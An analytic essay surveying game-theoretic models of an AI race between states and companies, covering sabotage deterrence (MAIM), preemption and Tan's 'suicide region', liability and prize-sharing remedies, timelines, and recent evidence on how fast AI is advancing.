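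Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state should race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese success as bad as losing control, holding back is the riskier choice. Inspections could reduce the 20%, and Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections need not be perfect, because a state needs less trust the more it values mutual restraint over a mutual race.

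### When acceleration pays

Either game can arise in the model in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI first. That country gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

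The expected payoffs for country 1 are:

| | Country 2 at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 at baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If country 2 stays at the baseline, country 1 gains by accelerating only if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If country 2 accelerates, country 1 incurs c whether or not it accelerates, so it always gains by accelerating too. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the condition holds. When c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint becomes stable, but a mutual race is stable too.

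Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. At c = 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone and 60 if both hold back, so both accelerate and get 50 each. At c = 40, a country gets only 44 by accelerating alone, so neither wants to go first. But if both are already accelerating and getting 20 each, a country that slowed down alone would get −4.

With the same payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country if it believes the chance that its rival will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 60% at c = 40 and 24% at c = 100.

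An important assumption is that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues suggest changing this in later work. In the example, if the second country to accelerate added more than 24 to the shared cost, it would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with each country threatening to accelerate for good if the other does. Restraint is then easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that a mutual baseline brings better returns in the meantime than a mutual race. That may not be true of AI, where faster progress has brought companies customers and investment. The countries must also be able to see each other's pace. (The model leaves out the decision of when to deploy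 a finished system, which other models take up.)

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much leaders would have to fear losing control before a moratorium served their own interests. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence will cause a catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

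For two equally capable states, with the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe victory, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers them too. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

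A "pause" in this model is a delay to make the technology safe, after which one of the two states still wins. The thresholds would be higher for a state that had to give up superintelligence altogether.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited now but improving, because people increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But newer evidence supports them. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the most advanced AI development, and the heads of several rival companies supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. However, the relevant value of C is the one American and Chinese leaders believe, and nobody has measured it.

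A second RAND model predicts worse outcomes because it includes sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by adopting a policy of sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. As in the other models, cooperation becomes possible only when the players account for shared dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

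The threat of sabotage can discourage a sprint only if holding back gives a state some safety from attack. In the single-round version of Root's game, a state can expect sabotage even if it holds back, so the threat does nothing to discourage a sprint.

### What a threat has to achieve

Suppose a successful sprint is worth V, restraint is worth R, and an attack that stops the sprint costs the sprinter K. If the chance of being stopped is q, the sprint is worth (1 − q)V − qK on average. Restraint is better when:

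q > (V − R) / (V + K)

Let R be 20 and K be 60. If the prize is worth 100, the threat has to succeed more than 50% of the time (80/160). If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to about 92% (980/1,060).

This is a problem for MAIM, because its advocates expect the prize to be enormous. A threat that would stop a government from seeking a modest lead could easily fail to stop one that expected to dominate the world. But the same expectation would make rivals more willing to attack, which raises q.

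To stop a sprint, the rival has to notice it, decide to attack and succeed in time, so q is the product of these three chances. If they are 90%, 80% and 90%, q is about 65%, which is enough to discourage a sprint for a prize of 100 but not for one of 1,000. For q to reach 92%, each chance would have to be about 97%. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI progress could justify starting a war, so a 97% chance that the rival decides to attack would be hard to defend.

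Heavier punishment lowers the threshold only slowly. For a prize of 1,000, K would have to rise from 60 to 960 to bring the threshold back to 50%. Such a punishment would probably have to be close to all-out war, and the sprinter might not believe that its rival would risk it. Raising the reward for restraint works slightly better, point for point, because the state receives the reward for certain but suffers K only if someone stops it. With R at 500, the threshold is about 47%. The reward would probably have to include a share in the benefits of AI, and promises of that kind are subject to the commitment problem.

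The sprinter's fear of its own technology can discourage a sprint more than either. Suppose a prize of 1,000 comes with a 15% chance of a catastrophe that the leader values at −5,000. If nobody stops the sprint, it is worth 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 5,000 = 100, and the threshold falls from 92% to 50%. Sabotage threats should therefore work best on leaders who already fear what they are building.

The value of restraint also depends on what the rival is doing. If a leader believes the rival is sprinting in secret, R might be −100 instead of 20. With V at 100 and K at 60, the threshold becomes 200/160, which is more than 1, so even certain sabotage would not deter the sprint. Sabotage fails to deter whenever the leader thinks holding back is worse than being attacked.

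Careless sabotage weakens the threat in a similar way. If a state that holds back still faces a 25% chance of an attack that would leave it with a loss of 60 instead of the benefits of restraint, the chance of sabotage needed to deter a sprint for a prize of 100 rises from 50% to 62.5%.

### How a threat can backfire

A threat gives a state that still wants to sprint a reason to do it quickly and in secret, since both make it harder to stop. Suppose a rival has an 8% chance each month of finding and stopping an open sprint, but only a 3% chance if the sprint is secret. The total chance of being stopped is then:

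| | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open sprint** | 86% | 63% | 39% |
| **Secret sprint** | 52% | 31% | 17% |

If the threshold is 50%, the threat discourages the slower open sprints and, by a narrow margin, the slowest secret one. It does not discourage the other three, which leave the least time for safety work and negotiation. However, if rushing lowered the value of the prize from 100 to less than about 72, the six-month open sprint would not be worth attempting either.

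In this example the threat only changes how the state sprints, because a state that values restraint at 20 would want a prize of 100 anyway. A threat can also make a cautious state sprint. Suppose steady development over five years is worth 120 and a sprint is worth 100, so the state prefers steady development. If the rival also sabotages ordinary projects, with a 1% chance each month of destroying them, the steady project has a 45% chance of being destroyed within the five years. Its expected value drops to about 38, while a secret twelve-month sprint is worth about 51. The state now does better to sprint, because a shorter project is exposed to sabotage for less time.

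This kind of backfire depends on the rival not distinguishing well between a sprint and ordinary progress when it chooses what to sabotage. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would prevent it only if the state trusted the rival to tell the two apart.

Fudenberg and Koh provide some formal support for the worry about secrecy. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced AI gets too far ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If one company is caught racing, the other will race too, and this threat restrains them both.

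When the risk of disaster is low, the threat of racing back cannot sustain restraint. When the risk is high, restraint can last no matter how long the companies can hide their progress. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough, because a longer delay gives the company that cheats a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Racing back is also a more credible threat than sabotage, since it does not require an attack on a nuclear power.

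Speed of detection matters in much the same way in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses agreements that special hardware in AI chips could help enforce. The first state to break an agreement might have about a 50% chance of winning the resulting race if the other side notices quickly, and a much better chance if it does not. Suppose the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster for both. If detection is quick, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than the agreement is worth, so the state should comply. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 80%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.44, which is more than the agreement is worth.

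### Preparations that a rival can see

Defenders of MAIM reply that a state cannot hide or protect a large project quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could sabotage a fortified data centre during its lengthy construction, and that insiders and hackers would still be a danger once it was built. Rivals could also threaten things the state values outside AI while it could still be persuaded to change course.

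Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. Extreme security would probably concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The effect on q could be large. In the earlier example, a secret six-month sprint has a 17% chance of being stopped. If the sprint first needs two years of visible construction, and a rival has a 5% chance each month of halting that work, the overall chance of being stopped rises to about 76%.

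This reply is convincing if a sprint needs new buildings, but weaker if a government can turn existing commercial data centres over to AI research. Satellite images would show little change, and companies can already keep models in their labs that are more capable than any they have released. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over several sites will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. A threat that deters a sprint this year might therefore fail a few years later, even if the rival is just as willing to carry it out.

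### Evidence from other settings

There is no direct evidence for either effect, because no government has openly adopted such a threat against AI projects. Barnett and Scher say they are very unsure how stable a regime of this kind would be.

Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some support to both sides. Iraq's secret enrichment work after the Osirak attack mostly escaped notice, which made it less likely to be stopped. Syria also built a reactor in secret, but Israel discovered it and destroyed it in 2007 before it began operating. A reactor is easier to recognise than a data centre that has switched from serving customers to automating research.

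Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that governments might carry out their threats, but players who end up fighting have not deterred each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the pressure to take risks came from being behind. The racing experiment did not cover sabotage, but if governments behave the same way, a state that loses a year to sabotage might take more risks to catch up.

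China's present behaviour is weak evidence of whether threats work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, concludes that Beijing does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but Washington has made no official threat that could explain this. If Washington did make one, Chinese leaders would learn that the Americans considered superintelligence worth risking a war over, and they might then value it more highly themselves.

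## The race as a choice of when to deploy

A government that reaches the end of a sprint still has to decide when to deploy its new AI. It could test the system for another year, but its rival might deploy in the meantime. RAND's prisoner's dilemma leaves out this decision because countries choose only how fast to work. Economists study it with *preemption games*, in which each player chooses when to act and acts sooner for fear of coming second. Preempting in this sense means acting first, which need not involve an attack.

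### Why uncertainty normally rewards waiting

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 today. In a year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances. A company that invests now gains 10. If it waits, it can choose to invest only if the value rises to 180, which gives it an even chance of gaining 80, worth 40 on average. The company does better by waiting because it avoids making an investment it could not undo if the value fell to 60.

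Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Weeds (2002), *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, gives a formula for when a company with no competitors should invest in a research project. With 5% interest and no expected growth in the project's value, the formula implies that the company should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost if the value typically moves by 20% a year, or about 3.3 times its cost if the value moves by 40%.

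A competitor can remove the advantage of waiting. If the first company to invest takes everything, waiting is worth nothing and the company should take its 10 at once. It should already have invested when the project was worth 101, because otherwise its rival would have.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that with two players, the threat of preemption makes going first worth no more than going second. If going first on some date were worth more, the other player would go slightly earlier, and so on back to a date when the two roles are worth the same. However, when preempting brings only a small gain, both players can adopt the technology late and at the same time.

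Weeds found another reason for delay. In her model, investing only starts a research project, so the rival can still respond and win. Each company may therefore hold back for fear of setting off a race, waiting even longer than a company with no competitors would. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away. The result is mildly encouraging for the start of an AI sprint but less so for deployment, when the rival may have no time left to respond.

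People in a laboratory behaved much as the theory predicts. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) found in *Preemption Games* that competition drastically lowered the value at which players invested. Players without competitors responded to changes in how the prize grew and fluctuated, but players with competitors hardly did. In the experiment, 72 people played 600 three-player games, according to the working paper. The losers received nothing, but no player's investment could ruin the others.

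### Tan's model

David Tan, a finance researcher, added the possibility of ruin. In *The Suicide Region* (2025, revised May 2026), he asks why the United States and China are speeding up when both the uncertainty and the danger seem to favour waiting.

Either of two states can deploy AGI at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the state that comes second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a global disaster that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed. The expected payoffs are:

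- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state is indifferent between the two when they are equal. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out, which leaves:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

If the second state gets nothing, I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.9, each state prefers to go first when the AGI is worth more than about 11. This threshold would be the same if D were a million.

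A state without a rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

With the same figures, this threshold is about 122. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 11 to 122, the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 50, a state expects to lose 65 if it deploys and 100 if its rival deploys instead. Raising D to 10,000 raises the upper threshold to about 1,122 but leaves the lower one at 11, so a worse disaster widens the region.

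The chance of a safe result rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ). Suppose λ is 0.5 a year and the AGI is worth 200 throughout. A state without a rival would need about 3.7 years of safety research to break even. Two rivals would each prefer to deploy first after about five weeks, when the chance of a safe result is 5% and both can expect to lose 950.

In a popular version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan says that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. In the five-week example, though, neither state would lose anything if neither deployed, so deploying makes sense only for a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy.

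### The nuclear comparison

Tan contrasts this result with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack keeps the peace, which is worth 0. The gain from a first strike must then exceed [I + (1 − π)D] / π, the threshold given earlier for disarming strikes. Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the threshold is about 122 when π is 0.9 and 1,020 when π is 0.5. Tan concludes that this kind of deterrence fails in a race to AGI, where D has no effect on the decision to go first.

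When S is 0, the nuclear formula is the same as the formula for a state deploying AGI without a rival, which is why 122 appears in both. The contrast therefore depends entirely on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, peace continues in the nuclear case but the rival deploys in the AI case. Leaders in a nuclear crisis may also expect the enemy to strike first, which is the fear Schelling studied, and leaders in an AI race may expect their rival to hold back.

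A small change to Tan's model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the rival will deploy if this state does not. With S at 0, deploying is better than waiting if:

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π

| Chance that the rival deploys | AGI must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 0% | 122 |

The disaster drops out of a state's decision completely only when its rival is certain to deploy. If the AGI is worth 50, a state should wait unless it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 65%. Two states can therefore keep waiting if both expect restraint, but will rush if both expect deployment. This makes the suicide region a trust dilemma, much like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, in which rational states could still avoid rushing.

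### When greater danger shortens the race

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan about danger. In their model, two companies advance a technology until they choose to stop, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company that stops still earns money from what it has already built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite time. After that, a company left racing alone would rather stop too, because the extra profit no longer justifies the risk. Its rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. In one example, the latest stopping time is about 3.5 units of time, and doubling the initial danger brings it forward to about 1.7.

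Slow detection can undo this. In another example, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome if news that a rival has stopped takes an average of more than 15 units of time to arrive. Doubling the danger raises this threshold to 35, so greater danger again makes it easier to stop.

Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop can be worse than slow detection. With the same figures and an average detection time of two units, both companies race until disaster if each believes the chance that the other is willing to stop is below about 9%. The threshold is low because disaster is very likely in the example if neither stops. Faster detection does not always help, since it can tempt each company to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped.

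The two models differ mainly in what stopping achieves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger ends when both companies stop, while Tan assumes that a state which waits cannot prevent the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh get closer to Tan's result when they let the danger continue after the race. A company then keeps going as long as the next step increases its profits by a larger percentage than:

(increase in the risk) / (discount rate + existing risk)

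Suppose the discount rate is 10% and the next step adds two percentage points of annual risk. If the existing risk is 10%, the step must increase profits by more than 10% to be worthwhile. If the existing risk is 30%, it must increase them by more than 5%. Companies already at high risk have less to lose, so they will accept more risk for a smaller gain.

Their main result also requires stopping to be permanent. A government could resume a paused project, which would remove the definite end point. However, the threat to resume might help keep a rival from cheating.

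*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports part of Tan's argument with a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. With fewer companies, achieving AGI has a positive expected value, and a company that credibly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too. Tan, by contrast, expects voluntary pauses to fail because they do not change the payoffs.

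### Is second place worth nothing?

Tan assumes that the first state to deploy safe AGI dominates the other in every field. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would bring such dominance. A state that would still get some of the benefits by deploying second has less reason to rush.

The effect is surprisingly small until the shares are nearly equal. With the earlier figures, giving the second state 30% of the value raises the threshold for going first from 11 to only 28, while giving it 45% raises the threshold to 111. Going first still brings the larger share, and since the disaster cancels out, only the deployment cost of 10 offsets that gain.

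Coming second could also have a negative payoff. If a side expects to lose 50 by living under a dominant rival, it would prefer to go first even if AGI had no other value.

No cancellation occurs in Roussel and colleagues' model, even when the winner takes everything, because a state that pauses can still win. The pressure to race in their model is strongest when the two states are equally advanced. In Tan's model, a state that waits has no chance of winning, an assumption that fits the last weeks of a race better than its earlier years.

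### Is disaster equally likely whoever deploys?

The cancellation also requires both states to expect the same risk from either side's AI. Tan drops this assumption in a part of the paper about what he calls the saviour's trap. A state that considers its own AI safer has an additional reason to go first, because it would be preventing a more dangerous deployment. With S at 0, the threshold becomes:

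V = [I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

Because D is so large, even tiny differences in safety matter. If a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 89% chance, the threshold falls from 11 to zero. If it thinks its rival's AI has a 91% chance, the threshold doubles to 22, and at 100% it is 122. The size of the disaster matters unless the two AIs are almost exactly equally safe.

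Governments may well trust their own engineers more than their rival's. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster, sometimes called a warning shot, could speed up the race by convincing each side that the other must not deploy first. The disaster could have a better effect if it persuaded each side that the other was now likely to wait. In the example with q at 50%, doubling D raises the threshold from 67 to 122.

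The harm might also fall more heavily on one state. An AI that took over the deploying state's power grid but failed to spread would harm that state much more than its rival, and the extra harm would not cancel out.

### What a threat against the deployer changes

Tan argues against deterrence on the grounds that there is no credible second strike. A winner with a safe AGI would be too strong to punish, and an unsafe AGI would ruin everyone anyway. AI deterrence avoids part of this difficulty because the rival acts before deployment.

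A penalty that falls only on the deployer raises the threshold for going first because it does not cancel out. Suppose a state that moves to deploy faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 200, imposed before it can use the AGI to protect itself. The expected penalty is 100, and the threshold rises from 11 to (10 + 100)/0.9, or about 122. This modest threat discourages deployment more than a shared disaster with a loss of 1,000.

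Sabotage also reduces the chance that anyone deploys at all. Let s be the chance that either state can stop the other's deployment, and K the cost to the state whose deployment fails. If each state expects the other to try, going first is better when:

V > (I + sK) / [(1 − s)π]

If a state has a 65% chance of being stopped, at a cost of 60, AGI must be worth more than about 156 for it to deploy when it expects its rival to deploy. The cost of a disaster again drops out of this comparison, because sabotage makes a disaster less likely by the same amount whichever side deploys. If the rival were sure to wait, the state would need a value of about 267 to break even. Mutual sabotage therefore moves the suicide region from 11–122 to 156–267 without narrowing it. A 65% chance of being stopped is enough to prevent deployment if AGI is worth 50, but the chance would have to be about 93% if AGI is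 worth 1,000.

The result changes if only one state can sabotage the other. If that state has a 65% chance of stopping its rival, it should wait unless AGI is worth more than about 83. It can be more patient because waiting no longer leaves the outcome to its rival.

The same threat could also shorten safety testing. Suppose safe AGI is worth 1,000, an unsafe result loses 1,000, and another year of tests would raise the chance of a safe result from 80% to 90%. Leaving out the cost of deployment, deploying now is worth 600. If there is a 20% chance of sabotage during the year, with a loss of 60, waiting is worth 628 and the state should keep testing. If the chance is 30%, waiting is worth 542 and the state should deploy now. A rival trying to deter only deployment would need to exempt testing from its threat, but it might not be able to tell a final test from preparations to deploy.

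Tan expects better monitoring to reduce risk early in the race and increase it near the end. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to work on safety. A state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Under AI deterrence, it could sabotage the rival's project instead, which might prevent a catastrophic deployment but could start a war.

### Liability and prize-sharing

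Tan's first remedy is a private liability, a cost that only the deployer would bear. Before deploying AGI, a developer would place money in an escrow account or catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. If the developer expects to lose an amount P with probability 1 − π, the threshold becomes:

V = [I + (1 − π)P] / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan finds that when the winner takes everything, P should be twice D, because a disaster would harm both states. In the running example, a liability of 2,000 raises the threshold from 11 to 233, the point at which deployment benefits the two states together. A liability of 200 would raise it only to 33.

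Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. But the trigger he describes could work with less money than his formula requires. If deploying without a certificate always forfeited the collateral, collateral of 200 would have the same effect as 2,000 in this example, because the deployer would no longer have a 90% chance of getting the money back.

A government could impose such a rule on companies more easily than anyone could impose it on governments. No court could make Washington or Beijing deposit the money, and either might exempt its own national project in an emergency. Money held abroad would be easier to seize, but losing it may not change a government's mind. Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine. Tan concedes that a state might consider the forfeit a reasonable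 price for total dominance.

His second remedy is to share the prize through a treaty version of a *windfall clause*, a promise to distribute the gains from advanced AI. The share needed to raise the threshold to the jointly beneficial level is:

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With the running figures, the winner would have to give away about 48%. The share has to grow as the possible disaster gets worse.

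A treaty that shared the gains after deployment would run into Fearon's commitment problem. The states would have a better chance if they shared control before deployment, for example by running a joint project from which neither could remove the AI alone. Each would have to give up some independence before knowing whether it would have won the race.

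## Fast progress and uncertain timelines

An agreement to share control of AI could take years to negotiate, and nobody knows how many years are left. Discussions of AI "timelines" often conflate how soon decisive AI will arrive, how long the final rise to it will last, and how unsure each government is about both. An early arrival leaves less time for diplomacy, while a short final rise leaves less time to stop a project that is already close to success. The arrival date and the length of the rise can vary independently, so a rise that begins in 2040 could take three months and one that begins next year could take eighteen.

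### The time a threat needs

Suppose the final rise begins when a project crosses its rival's red line, such as fully automated AI research, and ends when the project's owner can fend off any attack. The rival can stop it only if:

detection time + decision time + execution time < length of the final rise

If a government needs three months to notice a rival AI project's rise, one month to decide to attack and one month for the attack to take effect, it needs five months in all. An 18-month rise leaves 13 months, enough for a warning, negotiations or a second attempt. A three-month rise is over by the time the government notices it. A state that expects its own project to rise this quickly has little reason to fear the threat of attack.

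A government can shorten each step, but doing so has drawbacks. Faster detection usually means accepting weaker evidence. Hidden access to the rival's networks speeds up execution but may expire before anyone needs it. Orders written in advance speed up the decision but make it harder to reconsider. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations spent more than a year considering an attack on China's nuclear programme, so one month may be optimistic for a decision.

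Suppose a government initially sees a 10% chance that its rival's final rise has begun. Each month it gets evidence that is twice as likely if the rise has begun as if it hasn't. The government needs two months to decide and attack.

| Months of evidence | Chance that the rise is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 88% |
| 16 | over 99.9% |

If the rise takes 18 months, the government can collect evidence for 16 months before it has to decide, compared with only one month if the rise takes three. In the three-month case, its suspicion will have reached 18% when it has to decide.

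In the earlier example of a secret sprint, a strike on suspicion was worthwhile if the probability of a sprint was above about 44%. A government with those payoffs should not attack at 18%, so its threat against a three-month rise is empty. But if its leaders put the harm from losing the race at 400 instead of 100, the threshold drops to about 11%. They should then attack after one month, despite an 82% chance that they are wrong about the rise.

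The problem is less severe if evidence depends on the project's progress rather than on elapsed time. The government would then learn as much in one month of a three-month rise as in six months of an 18-month rise, and it could be 88% sure before it had to act. Some signs, such as a sudden improvement in the rival's cyberattacks, might work this way, but recruiting an informant or interpreting intercepted messages would still take time.

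Leaders may not know whether a rise would be long or short. Suppose they put the harm at 400, have one month of evidence and could become almost certain by waiting several more. Attacking now is worth about 25 more on average than never attacking. Waiting is worth about 58 more than never attacking if any rise would be long, and no more if it would be short. They should wait unless they put the chance of a short rise above about 56%.

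Two governments with the same evidence could therefore act differently because they disagree about speed. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. If American policy circles expect a sudden arrival, as Transformer found, Washington is more likely than Beijing to strike early, and Beijing may not realise how alarming its progress looks to Washington.

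Clark thinks advisers who explain how quickly AI might advance help government leaders prepare, but may also make those leaders more likely to consider striking first.

In the case for MAIM, IAPS identifies the safest path as the United States and China advancing slowly together under a continued threat of sabotage. Slow progress would give the threat time to work, but it is much less clear that the threat could slow progress down if one side already expected AI to advance quickly.

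### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Fast progress might still be safer overall if it ended a dangerous period. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long wait for AGI, during which states have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in code, data and private computing clusters.

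Kreps thinks faster and more open development would give states less time to misjudge each other. She also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. It could simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade, for example, or warn leaders about the indirect effects of sanctions. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Brundage takes nearly the opposite view in the same volume. He thinks fast competition is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. By 2025, companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also doubts that the leading companies could stop a determined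 state from stealing their models, so a faster American project might speed up its rivals too.

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, so going faster could shorten the wait very little.

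Other forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different milestones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner.

Kreps and Brundage also differ about openness. Kreps assumes governments and companies can see each other's test results and roughly how much computing power they use. She admits that openness might hurt a state if its rival is not open, and that China might prefer secrecy. The volume's editors suggest that the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely.

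If a long, uncertain race carries a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk over 20 years is about 33%. Ending the race in three years through faster progress cuts the total to about 6% at the same yearly risk, but the total returns to about 33% if haste raises the yearly risk to about 13%. Kreps's case is therefore quite strong if speed removes 17 dangerous years and makes the remaining three only slightly worse, but weak if AGI was only three years away anyway. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, which Brundage would not accept.

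Progress since 2025 has favoured Brundage on dates. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic mathematicians working with the company's Claude models released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. However, Kreps can point to some voluntary openness, because two of the leading American companies now publish a measure of their progress that they used to keep private.

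### How fast is AI advancing?

The measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a raw model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

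Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper examined 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

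The difference is large enough to affect the timing of a threat. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's models began producing a series of important results on open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76, and that another jump in ability might come between 0.68 and 0.70. A fall of 0.07 would have taken more than three years at the old rate but would take five to six months at the new one, about as long as the government in the first example needed to detect, decide and attack.

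The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The steep fall could therefore be a backlog of ideas and computing power arriving at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation.

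Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

Two broader indexes of ability do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A rival government watching the loss might conclude that OpenAI had begun to sprint, while one watching the indexes might see nothing unusual. Publishing data reduces the ambiguity Kreps describes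 only if both sides agree on how to read it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its four broader measures sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration, possibly because that test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Anthropic's models have recently improved at about 1.9 times the historical rate, according to a METR estimate that 虎嗅网 cites.

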